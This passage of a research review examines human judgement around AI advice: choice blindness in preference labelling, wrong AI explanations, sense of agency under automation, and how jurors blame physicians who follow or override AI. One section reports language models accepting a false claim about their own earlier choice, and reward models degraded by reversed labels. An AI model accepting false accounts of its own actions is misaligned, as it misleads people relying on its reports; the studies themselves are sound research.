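Rahman and colleagues' results also suggest that an operator's opinion of a machine doesn't reliably indicate how much it influences them. Personalised arguments led more people to change their rankings but didn't improve their opinion of the AI. An organisation that asked its staff only whether they trusted a system could therefore miss a change in how often they follow its advice.

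### Defending an answer one rejected

Developers train language models partly on people's choices between pairs of answers. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, used this task to test for choice blindness, which Johansson, Hall and colleagues had first shown with photographs of faces. Fifty people recruited online each chose the better answer in 20 pairs of AI-written answers. On some trials, they then had to explain their choice in writing, with only one answer on the screen. Four times per person, the computer displayed the answer they had rejected, under a heading that identified it as their choice.

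Participants pointed out the swap in 18 of 200 cases, or 9%. None of the other 182 justifications said that the wrong answer was on the screen, but they varied a lot in what they described:

| What the written justification contained | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A statement that this was not the answer they had chosen | 18 | 9% |
| Reasons that fitted the answer they had really chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
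| Reasons that fitted the rejected answer on the screen | 42 | 21% |
| Only general praise, such as "Good response" | 71 | 35.5% |

Only the 42 justifications in the third row clearly give reasons for a choice the participant had not made. In one, a participant had chosen an answer that explained why people associate Lucifer with the planet Venus. The screen then showed a rival answer, which described Lucifer as itself a planet and the brightest object in the night sky after the moon and the sun. The participant praised this information as specific and accurate. It cannot have been the reason for the choice, because the chosen answer did not contain it.

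Wu treats the 69 justifications in the second row, by contrast, as a sign of implicit memory for the original choice. These participants may have remembered why they chose an answer and written that down without reading the screen closely, so their reasons could be entirely true. The 71 vague justifications fit either answer, so they don't show a false account either. The 91% rate of undetected swaps is therefore much higher than the rate at which people made up reasons, which was about one in five in this experiment.

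Some participants probably noticed more than they said. Eleven pointed out at least one swap during the task, and another nine described the swapping in a questionnaire afterwards, together making up 40% of the group. Some of those nine may have suspected a website error and carried on, while others may have realised what had happened only while answering the questionnaire.

The choices may also have been easy to forget. Participants agreed with the preferences already recorded for these pairs only 56% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance, which suggests many pairs were close calls or matters of taste. Someone who had rejected an answer after a long comparison would probably be harder to fool.

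Language models first sorted the justifications, and three further model raters then reviewed the third category. Wu writes that the initial classifications were also checked by hand, but that more human validation would strengthen confidence in them. The 21% depends on deciding which of two similar texts a short comment describes, which is harder than spotting an explicit complaint about a swap.

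Nobody in this experiment was taking a machine's advice. Its findings apply more naturally to staff who choose between AI-written drafts all day and must later explain one of their choices. If the file contains a draft they didn't choose, some of them may defend it.

Wu also argues that choice blindness threatens the training of AI systems. He trained reward models, which learn to score answers from people's choices, after randomly reversing some of the choices in the data. Reversing 10% of them lowered the smaller model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, so developers might not notice. The average gap between that model's scores for better and worse answers halved when about 16% of the choices were reversed. In a larger model, it halved at about 33%. These results describe the damage wrong data would do, but they don't show that people's data are wrong, because the swap in the human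 experiment came after participants had chosen, and in real training the original choice would stay on file.

In a related test, Wu had 15 language models each choose an answer and then told them, falsely, that they had chosen the other one. Nine accepted this in no more than 1.5% of cases, and the other six in 4% to 33%. When he had the models state their first choice without any reasoning, one model's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 52%, although six models still rejected nearly every false statement. At least some of these models could more easily reject a false account of their choice when they could still see their earlier written reasons, though newer models may behave differently.

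### Reasons taken from a wrong explanation

Many AI systems now explain their advice, and an operator may later repeat the explanation as her own. The explanation can be wrong even when the advice is right. Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Be Fooled*, studied what people learn in such cases. They had 160 online participants classify photographs of buildings as Art Nouveau, Art Deco or Georgian.

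Participants first sorted six photographs of buildings by architectural style alone. They then sorted 12 more, either without help or with one of three kinds of AI support, and finally another six alone. The AI always named the right style, but for one group it justified its answer with features of a different style. For example, it might cite features typical of Georgian houses as the reason a building was Art Nouveau. The researchers limited these wrong explanations to features visible in the photograph, so looking at the building did not expose the error. However, while sorting with AI support, participants could open a correct description of each style with one click.

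At the end, participants described and explained the three styles in their own words. A language model scored these descriptions, and its scores agreed fairly well with those of two human raters.

| Support for the 12 photographs | Correct with support | Correct afterwards, alone | Score for describing the styles |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8% | 51.3% | 57.2% |
| Correct style, no explanation | 87.9% | 65.4% | 62.4% |
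| Correct style, correct explanation | 92.5% | 72.5% | 60.0% |
| Correct style, wrong explanation | 86.0% | 63.3% | 54.6% |

The group given wrong explanations described the styles worst. After correction for multiple comparisons, it scored significantly lower than only one other group, the people given the right style without an explanation (*p* = 0.046). Its differences from the groups given correct explanations or no help could be due to chance. Even the significant result is fragile, because Spitzer and colleagues tested only whether wrong explanations did harm. Testing for an effect in either direction would double the *p*-value to about 0.09.

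Spitzer and colleagues also write that wrong explanations damaged people's ability to do the task alone afterwards, but their figures give this claim little support. The group given wrong explanations got 63.3% of the last photographs right, not significantly fewer than any other group, and had improved by about 11 percentage points since the start. When the AI support ended, its accuracy fell by nearly the same amount as that of the group without explanations. The wrong explanations may have left people with worse reasons for their answers, but there is little evidence that they made those answers less accurate.

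A participant who sorts most buildings correctly but describes the styles wrongly looks competent until someone asks for an explanation. Checking an operator's work only by its results would miss the false reason, which may lead to a mistake on the next case.

The study provides some evidence that people absorb reasons from a machine, even when they could easily check them. Whether they are rationalising when they repeat those reasons depends on how they decided. A participant who believed the AI's explanation and chose the style because of it is giving her real reason, even though the explanation is false. She is rationalising if she copied the AI's answer and only later cited its explanation as her reason. Spitzer and colleagues asked people to describe the styles, not to explain particular choices, so their results do not show which of these happened.

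Reasons taken from an AI system are hard to detect in a file. If the system flags an irregular edge on a scan and the physician's notes mention it too, a reviewer may think both found it independently, when the physician only copied the wording from the screen.

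## Whether operators feel less responsible when a machine shares the decision

Diffusion of responsibility means feeling less personally responsible when other people, or a machine, share a task. One might expect an operator who adopts a machine's decision, and perhaps the reasons given for it, to feel less responsible for the result.

John Darley and Bibb Latané introduced the idea of diffusion of responsibility to explain why people often fail to help in an emergency when others are present. In their 1968 experiment, each student sat alone in a room and listened over an intercom to what seemed to be other students, one of whom appeared to have a seizure. The other voices were recordings. Of the students who believed they alone could hear the seizure, 85% went for help before it ended, compared with 62% of those who thought one other student was listening and 31% of those who thought four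 were.

The experiment measured how often students helped, and Darley and Latané inferred from this how responsible the students felt. But a student might also have not helped because she assumed someone else had already gone for help. Similarly, a pilot who relies on the computer to find faults may feel that finding them is partly the computer's job, which is diffusion of responsibility, or he may feel fully responsible but believe that the computer would have reported any fault. Asking people doesn't easily settle this. Participants in the bystander experiments insisted that the other people had not influenced them, and Nisbett and Wilson cited their denial as an example of how poorly people report the causes of their behaviour.

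### Feeling responsible and being responsible

Diffusion of responsibility concerns only how responsible a person feels. Suppose software wrongly clears a scan, and a physician signs the report without looking at the image. She may feel that the mistake was the software's, while the patient's family blames the hospital. Whether she is in fact responsible depends on other things, such as whether she had the time and the duty to look.

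People who feel less responsible may also be right. A clerk who records a category that a program chose and she could not check has contributed less to the decision than a clerk who chose the category herself. To show that people feel less responsible than they should, an experiment has to keep their actual contribution the same with and without the machine.

### Ratings and time estimates

Most experiments measure the sense of agency, the experience of causing an action and its effects. Few ask people directly how responsible they feel. *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act* (Didion, Garaialde and Coyle, 2026) distinguishes a judgement of agency, which people make consciously after the event, from a feeling of agency, which is in the background while they act.

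Researchers measure the judgement by asking participants to rate, for example, how much control they felt. To measure the feeling, they often use intentional binding, people's tendency to judge an act and its effect as closer together in time when they caused the effect themselves. A participant might press a key, hear a tone a fraction of a second later, and estimate the delay. If her estimates are shorter when she chose to press the key than when a device moved her finger, researchers take the difference as a sign that she felt she caused the tone. Participants usually don't know what their estimates are used to measure, so they can't easily adjust them to look good.

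Neither method measures responsibility itself. A driver who skids on ice into a parked car may feel that she had no control and still feel responsible for the damage. Binding is also of little use for studying omission errors, because a nurse who misses a problem has taken no action whose effect she could time.

Researchers also disagree about whether binding measures agency at all. Woolford and Suzuki (2026), in *Intentional binding reflects pair dynamics and sense of agency*, cite a virtual-reality experiment in which people showed the same shortening of time when they watched a simulation of their own arm press a key. On this view, binding occurs when people perceive that one event caused another, whether or not they intended it. A short estimate of the interval would then show only that the participant connected the key press with the tone.

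### An autopilot with four settings

Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012), in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, used both methods to study automation. Thirteen people from a French aerospace laboratory, who had no particular expertise in flying, watched a simulated aircraft follow a route. When another aircraft got in the way, software pointed out the conflict. Avoiding it took three further steps, which the experimenters divided differently between person and machine:

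| Setting | Chooses a new heading | Enters it | Activates it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full operator control | Person | Person | Person |
| Machine suggests the heading | Machine | Person | Person |
| Machine suggests and enters the heading | Machine | Machine | Person |
| Full automation | Machine | Machine | Machine |

A message appeared 0.75, 1.5 or 2.25 seconds after activation and showed whether the manoeuvre had resolved the conflict. Participants estimated this delay on each trial. After nine trials at one setting, they rated from 0 to 3 how strongly they felt they had caused the manoeuvre.

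As automation increased, participants gave lower ratings and judged the delays to be longer. Berberian and colleagues interpret both changes as a gradual loss of the sense of agency.

Under full automation, participants did not press a button and instead estimated the delay between a green light and a sound, so their estimates are hard to compare with the others. The other three settings are more informative because participants had to press the same button in each to make the aircraft turn. In the third, they were in a similar position to a physician who approves an AI system's recommendation with a click. They had a weaker sense of having caused the manoeuvre than when they had chosen the heading themselves, even though their approval was just as necessary.

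Berberian and colleagues point out that the ratings followed people's actual control. People had contributed less to the decision, so their ratings don't show that they underestimated their part.

The time estimates are harder to interpret. They did not differ significantly between the settings when the delay was 0.75 seconds. People also tend to experience time as shorter when something occupies them, so participants who had just chosen and entered a heading may have judged the delay shorter because they were still thinking about it. The two measures correlated strongly within each participant (−0.84 on average), but each correlation covered only four settings. Any two measures that change steadily with automation would correlate strongly across so few settings, even if they reflected different things.

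Automation can also increase the sense of agency. *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?* (Pagliari, Chambon and Berberian, 2022) reviews several studies in which automation weakened it, but also describes a game in which players moved a dot and a computer ignored only their incorrect commands. When a delay in the response made the game very difficult, players felt more agency with this help than when the computer carried out every command. People may care more about whether the dot goes where they want than about whether they moved it unaided. If so, a machine that helps operators do what they already intend may not make them feel less responsible.

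### When the two measures disagree

Woolford and Suzuki found that people's ratings could fall sharply while their time estimates hardly changed. Forty-six students, seated in pairs, each held a motorised arm that moved a cursor on a screen. They used it to press one of two virtual buttons, heard a tone, and estimated the delay. Sometimes a student controlled the cursor alone and sometimes shared it with the other student. In a third condition, the student shared it with a computer that picked a button at random and pulled the student's hand towards it. The ratings of agency ran from −3 to +3, and the delays are in milliseconds:

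| Who controlled the cursor | Average rating of agency | Estimate of a 300 ms delay | Estimate of a 500 ms delay | Estimate of a 700 ms delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The student alone | 2.57 | 314 | 489 | 682 |
| The student and another student | 0.24 | 387 | 507 | 661 |
| The student and a computer | −2.24 | 341 | 491 | 632 |

Averaged over the three delays, students estimated 495 milliseconds when they acted alone and 488 with the computer, excluding five students who could not reliably tell the shortest delay from the longest. If binding measured the feeling of agency, the estimate with the computer should have been clearly higher, because almost all the students reported not feeling in control. The result fits the view that binding reflects a perceived link between cause and effect, since the button still produced the tone whoever had chosen it.

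Woolford and Suzuki's experiment conflicts less with the autopilot experiment than it first appears to. Its longest delay was 700 milliseconds, and Berberian and colleagues found no significant difference at 750. When the students worked in pairs, their estimates were related to their sense of agency. Those who felt they had pressed the button intentionally gave shorter estimates, relative to their own solo estimates, than those who did not. Woolford and Suzuki could not make the same comparison for the computer, because hardly anyone felt in control when working with it.

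Didion and colleagues found the opposite mismatch in experiments where people gave an instruction and a computer acted on it. Participants' time estimates showed binding for the computer's first action but not for the final outcome. But they judged that they had caused the outcome if it was meaningful and their instruction was specific. Similarly, someone who tells an AI system to send a letter may feel little connection with the letter as it goes out but accept, when asked, that she caused it to be sent.

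Didion and colleagues therefore recommend that designers encourage people to think deliberately about their responsibility. This may help people recognise their part in an outcome, though someone can accept responsibility for a letter she hasn't read. There is also reason to be careful about using binding as evidence about operators. A manager who asks a caseworker to take responsibility for a decision wants her to recognise it as hers, and a rating probably measures that better than her estimate of a delay.

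### A second player who does nothing

One problem with ratings is that people may claim to have had little control to avoid blame. *Losing Control in Social Situations* (Beyer, Sidarus and colleagues, 2018) provides some evidence that avoiding blame doesn't fully explain low ratings.

Participants believed they were playing a game with a stranger, but a program controlled the other player. In each of 60 rounds, a balloon inflated at an unpredictable speed. A participant who pressed a button to stop it lost between 1 and 30 points, and usually lost fewer by waiting longer. If the balloon burst, the loss was 80 to 99 points. In half the rounds the other player could also stop the balloon, and the participant then lost no points. This gave participants a reason to leave the job to the other player, as a bystander might.

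After each round, participants rated from 1 to 8 how much control they had felt over the number of points they lost. Beyer and colleagues analysed only the rounds in which the participant had stopped the balloon. The other player had done nothing in these rounds, and the screen showed clearly who had acted. The 20 participants in the main analysis still rated their control 0.54 points lower when the other player was present (95% confidence interval 0.12 to 0.95).

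Unlike the autopilot experiment, this one kept the participant's actual contribution the same. One could object that a participant has less control if someone else might act first, but by the time of the rating, no one else had done so.

People also felt less control when they lost more points, whether or not the other player was present. If they had wanted to shift blame, the other player's presence should have lowered their ratings of control most after large losses. Beyer and colleagues found no sign of this and concluded that participants were not strategically blaming the other player for bad results.

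That seems right for this game, but the participants had very little to be blamed for. A thousand points were worth £1, so the largest loss in these rounds was three pence. The sample of 20 participants could also have been too small to detect a modest tendency to shift blame. The crew of a ship that has destroyed an airliner has a far stronger motive to shift blame, and we can't tell from these results how such people would describe their control.

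Beyer and colleagues suggest that people feel less control because working out what the other player will do makes their own choice harder. Brain scans gave this idea limited support. A region often involved in thinking about other people's intentions was more active both when the other player was present and when participants felt less control. But a test found no evidence that this activity explained the effect of the other player's presence.

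A machine might not have the same effect, since the participants thought they were playing with a person. A radiologist who reads a scan with software does not have to guess whether it will act before she does. The driver of a car with automatic emergency braking is closer to the participants' position, because he may wait to see whether the car brakes. Feeling less in control also did not make participants' results worse in the game. The balloon burst in an average of 6.0 of the 30 rounds with the other player and 10.2 of the 30 without, partly because the program acting as the other player sometimes stopped it.

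### Whether people check less because they feel less responsible

Pagliari and colleagues suggest that a weaker sense of agency could lead operators to disengage from their task. They cite a driving study in which drivers held the wheel and watched the road when reminded, but still failed to stop the car from hitting an object. These drivers had clearly disengaged, but the study does not show that a loss of agency was the cause. They may have expected the car to avoid the object. Disengagement could also weaken the sense of agency, because someone who has stopped checking a machine has good reason to feel that she is no longer making the decisions.

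Skitka's simulated flights provide the most direct evidence linking responsibility to automation bias. After the flights, she asked the students who had flown with an automated aid whether it had allowed them to "off-load responsibility" for watching the gauges and for reporting their position on the map. Students who agreed more strongly tended to make more omission errors (a correlation of 0.44) and more commission errors (0.66).

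These are strong correlations for a questionnaire, although with 39 students the second is compatible with a true value from about 0.4 to 0.8. But Skitka did not vary how responsible the students felt, so she could not show that feeling less responsible caused the errors. What the students had done during the flights may have shaped their answers, as with their estimates of the aid's reliability. The question is also ambiguous. A student who says the aid let her off-load responsibility for the gauges may mean that she felt less responsible, or only that she had stopped looking at them. In the second case, the correlation means little more than that students who did not check the gauges made more errors. Some students may also have followed the aid because they believed it made them more accurate, and then agreed with any statement that described it as useful.

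### People who habitually leave decisions to others

Mei, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Passing the Buck to AI*, studied what psychologists call buck-passing, a habit of leaving decisions to others. They asked 810 online volunteers how they usually make decisions, including how far they agreed with statements such as "I prefer that people who are better informed decide for me." The volunteers then judged whether ten statements about food were facts or myths, and could choose to see ChatGPT's answer to each, followed by its explanation. Six of the ten answers were right, and the instructions warned that the AI might be inaccurate.

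People who scored high on buck-passing looked at the AI's answer for 33% of the statements, compared with 25% for those who scored low. People with higher scores also reported relying more on the AI and spent less time reading its explanations.

The differences in accuracy were small. High scorers judged 68% of the statements correctly and low scorers 71%, and Mei and colleagues report no significant difference in performance between decision-making styles. Wrong AI answers seemed to mislead the people who looked at them. When the AI was wrong, volunteers were right 23% of the time if they had seen its answer and 57% if they had not. When the AI was right, they were right 90% of the time if they had seen its answer and 84% if they had not.

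With six in ten answers correct, looking at the AI's answer was therefore associated with accuracy about 10 percentage points lower. If the AI caused that whole difference, looking at an extra 8% of the answers would have lowered the buck-passers' accuracy by less than one percentage point. The true harm is uncertain, because people probably looked when they were already unsure and would have made more mistakes on those statements anyway.

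This study is correlational too. A habit of buck-passing can't be assigned at random, so people who have it may differ in other ways, such as how anxious they are about decisions. The study also doesn't measure how responsible anyone felt for their answers, and someone who prefers to leave a medical question to a better-informed person may be taking the decision very seriously.

### Changing how responsible people are

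To test whether responsibility affects errors, researchers have to vary it while keeping the machine the same. Skitka came close when she compared students who flew alone with students who flew in pairs, all with the same fallible aid. Students in pairs shared the monitoring. Diffusion of responsibility should make each of them less watchful, but having a second person should also help them catch more mistakes.

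The 48 pairs and the 48 students who worked alone did not differ significantly in omission or commission errors. Together, all crews averaged 1.85 omission errors and 3.25 commission errors, each out of six opportunities.

This result is weaker evidence against diffusion of responsibility than it seems. Crews missed an average of 1.85 of the six events the aid did not announce, or about 31%. If two people each missed 31% of events independently, both would miss the same event only about 10% of the time. For a pair to do no better than a student alone, each member would have to miss about 55%. The pairs may therefore have lost the benefit of a second observer because each person watched less closely.

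There are other explanations. Some events may have been hard for everyone to notice, so partners tended to miss the same ones. The second student also had 75 multiplication problems to solve, and had to alert the first because only the first could press the buttons. Skitka recruited students either singly or in pairs, and does not report randomly assigning them to work alone or with a partner. Adding a person did not detectably help, but the study can't show whether either partner felt less responsible.

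*Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023) varied responsibility more directly in a hiring experiment. The 93 participants, mostly psychology students, each chose the best five of ten applicants for each of two jobs. A dashboard rated the applicants, but the researchers had made it overrate two and underrate one for each job. Participants could find these errors by opening pages with more detail.

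The researchers randomly assigned participants to receive different instructions. One group received only basic information. Another was also told that European data-protection law required them to verify the ratings, that they were responsible for the decision, and that they would later answer questions about their reasoning.

| For the first job | Basic information | Told they were responsible |
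|---|---|---|
| Detailed pages opened, on average | 8.32 | 10.47 |
| Correct applicants chosen, of five | 4.10 | 4.16 |

Neither difference was significant. For the second job, the group told they were responsible chose slightly fewer correct applicants (4.19 compared with 4.46), which could also be due to chance. Participants who opened more of the detailed pages tended to choose better applicants, so checking seemed to matter.

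Random assignment makes this experiment the best test of cause among these studies, but its result does not rule out a real effect. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in pages opened runs from about four fewer to eight more, so the instruction could have almost doubled the number of pages participants opened. Participants in every group also chose more than four of the five correct applicants on average, so their accuracy could not have improved much.

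It is also unclear how much the instruction changed what people felt. Afterwards, participants rated whether they had checked the dashboard because data-protection law made them feel responsible. The group told they were responsible scored 3.50 out of 5, compared with 2.64 for the group given basic information. But the second group had heard nothing about the law, so they had little reason to agree, however responsible they felt.

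Telling participants that they would be questioned about their reasoning added accountability, the expectation of having to justify a decision to someone else. Any effect of the instruction could therefore have come from feeling responsible or from expecting questions. Behaviour did not measurably change, and because the instruction combined both influences, this is somewhat stronger evidence against a large effect.

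Kupfer and colleagues had expected a different result, partly because an earlier flight-simulation study found less automation bias when experimenters made people responsible for their overall performance or accuracy. One plausible explanation they offer is that students in any experiment expect the researchers to evaluate them, so the group with basic information may have felt responsible as well. They also suggest that responsibility improves performance only when people are responsible for how they decide, not for the outcome. This second explanation fits their experiment poorly, because they had told participants to verify the ratings and to expect questions about their reasoning.

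## How others judge and blame the operator afterwards

Supervisors, investigators and sometimes jurors decide what happens to an operator after a mistake, regardless of how responsible she feels, and by then they usually know how the case ended.

### Hindsight bias and outcome bias

In 1975 Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as more foreseeable once one knows it. He gave people accounts of little-known events, such as a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and told some of them how the event had ended. Those readers gave that ending a higher probability than other readers did, even when he asked them to answer as if they did not know it.

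In a newer experiment, *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, people gave the actual outcome an average probability of 61% in hindsight and 50% in foresight. Those who began with hindsight gave 59%, then 49% when asked for a foresight judgement, so people can sometimes set the outcome aside. Hindsight bias also varies with the kind of judgement. In *Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, people's memories of their expectations shifted towards the outcome, but they rated it as less foreseeable after learning it than before.

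*Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) reports studies of outcome bias, the habit of rating a decision by its result, in which students evaluated other people's decisions. In one case, a physician performed a bypass operation on a 55-year-old man with a painful heart condition. The operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from it. On these figures, the man could expect to live another 10 years without the operation and about 13.8 with it (0.92 × 15), so operating was sensible. The students still rated the decision as better when the operation succeeded than when it killed him, although they knew everything relevant that the physician had known.

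That study had only 20 participants, but Aiyer, Kam and colleagues repeated it with 692 and found the same bias (*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, 2023).

A reviewer who overestimates how predictable a death was will probably also think the physician reckless, and Baron and Hershey suggested that this partly explains outcome bias. Blank, Diedenhofen and Musch, in *Looking back on the London Olympics*, found instead that hindsight bias and outcome bias affected people's evaluations independently. If they are right, giving a reviewer the correct risk won't be enough to prevent outcome bias. The students were told the risk was 8% and still rated the physician lower.

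### When the machine's advice stays on file

To criticise a decision, a reviewer needs an idea of what the operator should have done instead. Without AI advice to compare against, the reviewer has to imagine what a careful physician would have seen in the scan. Hindsight already makes this unfair to radiologists. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin, who wrote that it is hard to convince lay jurors to excuse a trained radiologist for missing an abnormality that even they can see once someone has pointed it out.

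According to *Radiologist burnout*, some institutions keep permanent records of AI findings with the images. A stored AI flag makes the radiologist's position worse because it points to the abnormality and its date shows that she could have known about it before the harm occurred.

The flag also shows a reviewer how the rejected option would have turned out, which people often never learn. Baron and Hershey found that students evaluating gambles rated the thinking behind a choice as worse if the option not chosen turned out well.

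Reviewers also see a biased sample of overrides. In the invented clinic, the machine flagged 99 patients whose scans the physician read as negative, and 18 of them were ill. Suppose she had sent all 99 home. The 81 healthy patients would have had no reason to complain. Any complaints would have come from the other 18, and in each of their files the machine was right. Someone who read only those files would conclude that her overrides were always mistaken, although four in five were correct. (Sending all 99 home was still the worse policy in that clinic, because a missed case did so much harm.)

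### Radiologists who miss what the software found

Michael Bernstein, a radiology researcher at Brown University, has led several experiments in which members of the public act as jurors in an invented malpractice case. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes one with more than 1,300 participants, who judged radiologists more to blame for missing an abnormality if an AI system had detected it. Bernstein said this could leave a radiologist worse off than if they had missed the same abnormality without AI.

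*How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* (Penn State Health News, 2026) reports that the same team had earlier found mock jurors to be more lenient if they knew the AI's error rates. That seems reasonable, because half the patients flagged in the hypothetical clinic were healthy, and a juror who did not know this might take a flag as near proof of disease.

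*Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice claims*, a preprint published in March 2026, describes the team's newest experiment. In both versions of the case, the AI correctly flagged a 50-year-old emergency patient's brain scan as abnormal, but the radiologist wrongly concluded that there was no bleeding. The patient received a blood thinner and then suffered irreversible brain damage. The versions differed in whether the radiologist read the scan once, with the AI's result in view, or twice, first without the result and then with it.

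Of the 142 participants told that the radiologist had read the scan once, 106 (75%) sided with the patient, compared with 74 of the 140 (53%) told that she had read it twice. The radiologist who read the scan twice had one more chance to find the bleed and still missed it, so a smaller mistake can't explain the leniency. Participants may have taken the first reading as a sign that she was using her own judgement.

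The researchers did not investigate whether that is the reason. More than half the participants still sided against her after two readings. AJMC (2026), a medical news outlet, adds that nobody knows whether two readings would reduce liability if the AI had also missed the abnormality.

### Physicians who accept or reject treatment advice

A physician can also face liability for following an AI system. In 2019 the legal scholars Price, Gerke and Cohen warned that malpractice law favours standard care, so physicians might increase their liability by accepting an AI's unusual recommendation. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested this concern on American adults in March 2020.

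Each participant read about a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI system recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug (900 mg every three weeks) or a nonstandard one (4,500 mg). Her physician accepted or rejected the advice, and the treatment harmed her. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made that decision, with higher ratings implying less liability.

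Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024. They added German physicians because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts, not juries.

| Average rating of the decision | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German physicians, 2023–24 | German adults, 2023 |
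|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted advice to give the standard dose | 5.77 | 5.45 | 6.03 | 5.24 |
| Rejected advice to give the standard dose | 3.87 | 4.74 | 5.31 | 4.73 |
| Accepted advice to give a nonstandard dose | 5.09 | 5.16 | 6.07 | 4.80 |
| Rejected advice to give a nonstandard dose | 4.55 | 5.03 | 5.79 | 4.94 |

(Tacconelli and colleagues print 60.07 for the German physicians' third rating, but 6.07 fits their other results.)

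The first two rows differ in both the physician's response to the AI and the dose given, because a physician who rejects advice to give the standard dose gives a nonstandard one. Comparing physicians who gave the same dose isolates the effect of agreeing with the AI. In 2020, those who gave the standard dose scored 5.77 if the AI had recommended it and 4.55 if it had not, a difference of 1.22 points. The difference was also 1.22 among those who gave the nonstandard dose. Giving the standard dose rather than the nonstandard one added only 0.68. Agreeing with the AI therefore protected physicians more than giving standard care did, which is not what Price and his co-authors expected.

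In the 2023 American sample, agreement with the AI added 0.42 points and standard care added 0.29. Tacconelli and colleagues say they replicated the earlier findings. This is fair for the overall pattern, but the advantage of agreeing with the AI shrank by about two-thirds. That drop does not establish that the public has become less impressed by AI, because the two teams used different recruitment companies and worded the question differently. Tacconelli and colleagues also excluded nearly half their American participants, compared with about a third in 2020.

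They also report that ratings for accepting and rejecting nonstandard advice were statistically equivalent. They counted differences of up to half a standard deviation, about 0.8 points here, as equivalent. That margin is wider than the 0.71-point gap between accepting and rejecting standard advice in the same sample, a gap they regard as important. The ratings for nonstandard advice are close, but the test is weak evidence that liability would be the same either way.

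The German physicians were more lenient than either group of laypeople and thought it as reasonable to accept nonstandard advice as standard advice. They came from four academic hospitals and may differ from the specialists whom courts appoint. Participants in all these studies read a short scenario by themselves, whereas real jurors hear experts from both sides and argue with each other before they decide.

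### What an operator would do to avoid blame

Suppose an operator cares only about avoiding blame. This is an illustration, not a description of real physicians. Let *q* be the chance that the machine is wrong, *B*ₒ the blame for overriding it when it was right, and *B*f the blame for following it when it was wrong. Her expected blame is (1 − *q*) × *B*ₒ if she overrides and *q* × *B*f if she follows, so she overrides when

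*q* > *B*ₒ / (*B*ₒ + *B*f)

Suppose an operator wants to minimise blame. If wrongly following the machine and wrongly overriding it bring equal blame, she overrides when the machine is more likely wrong than right. If a wrong override brings three times as much blame, she needs to be more than 75% sure that the machine is wrong before she overrides it.

Unequal blame can be appropriate, because one mistake may do more harm than the other. If blame were proportional to harm, a physician who minimised her expected blame would also minimise the expected harm. This no longer holds when blame depends on whether she agreed with the AI. Suppose the AI does not flag a patient, but the physician thinks he has a 30% chance of being ill. A missed case does nine units of harm and a needless biopsy does one. The expected harm is 0.3 × 9 = 2.7 units if she sends him home and 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 if she orders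 a biopsy, so she should override the AI. But if she would be blamed three times as much for wrongly overriding the AI as for wrongly following it, she would follow it to protect herself, nearly quadrupling the expected harm.

The chemotherapy studies allow a rough estimate of how much more blame physicians receive for wrongly overriding AI advice than for wrongly following it. The harm in each story implied that the AI had been wrong if the physician accepted its advice and right if she rejected it. If blame is measured as the distance from a perfect rating of 7, the 2020 ratings for standard-dose advice give 3.13 for wrongly overriding and 1.23 for wrongly following, a ratio of about 2.5 to 1. To minimise her expected blame, the physician would need to be 72% sure that the AI was wrong before overriding it. The 2023 American ratings give a ratio of about 1.5 to 1 and a threshold of 59%.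 For nonstandard advice, the thresholds are 56% in the 2020 ratings and 52% in the 2023 ratings.

These percentages are crude because a rating of 7 may not mean no blame at all, and a different starting point would change the ratios. The juror evidence supports the view that people judge overriding the AI more harshly than following it when it recommends standard care, but not by as much as three to one. When the advice is unusual, the evidence shows little or no difference. The radiology experiments also suggest a penalty for disagreeing with a correct AI, but they tested only missed abnormalities, not needless tests ordered after the AI has cleared a scan.

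An operator's behaviour depends on the blame she expects, and she may not know what jurors think. A physician who believes the warning by Price and his co-authors would be wary of following unusual advice. The Polish clerks who feared repercussions had probably never seen a survey about blame.

### How people divide blame between a person and a machine

In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?*, Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025) measured punishment with real money. Some participants had chosen between keeping 100 points for themselves and keeping 60 while 40 went to a charity. Some had first read advice, written by a person or by GPT-4, to choose one or the other. A representative sample of 633 Americans could then spend up to 20 of their own points to punish each such choice, and every point they spent took three from the person who had made it.

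| Average points spent on punishing a selfish choice | Advice from a person | Advice from an AI |
|---|---|---|
| After advice to be selfish | 4.35 | 4.33 |
| After advice to be generous | 6.21 | 6.03 |

Without any advice, the figure was 5.41. Bad advice therefore reduced the punishment by about a fifth, while ignoring good advice increased it. Whether the adviser was an AI made no difference. People also spent slightly more points on punishing a generous choice if it went against selfish advice (2.2, compared with 1.9 without advice). This fits the idea that people attract some blame simply for overriding advice, though the effect was small.

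Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, found that people held a worker more responsible for a team's error when the worker's partner was an AI than when it was a human. In their second study, 602 people read about a bank employee who processed loans with either an AI system or a colleague. The team had made an error, but participants weren't told who had caused it. They divided the responsibility on a scale from 0 to 100. When the team had falsified clients' financial information, they gave the employee 64.6 points if the partner was an AI and 51.4 if it was a colleague. When the team had made a filing error that made another team work overtime, the figures were 65.0 and 53.8.

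Nyilasy and colleagues think that people shift responsibility to the human because they see an AI as less free to choose. Participants rated the AI as less autonomous, and this statistically accounted for just under half of the effect. But the researchers measured judgements of autonomy and responsibility in the same participants and did not vary autonomy, so perceived autonomy may not be the cause.

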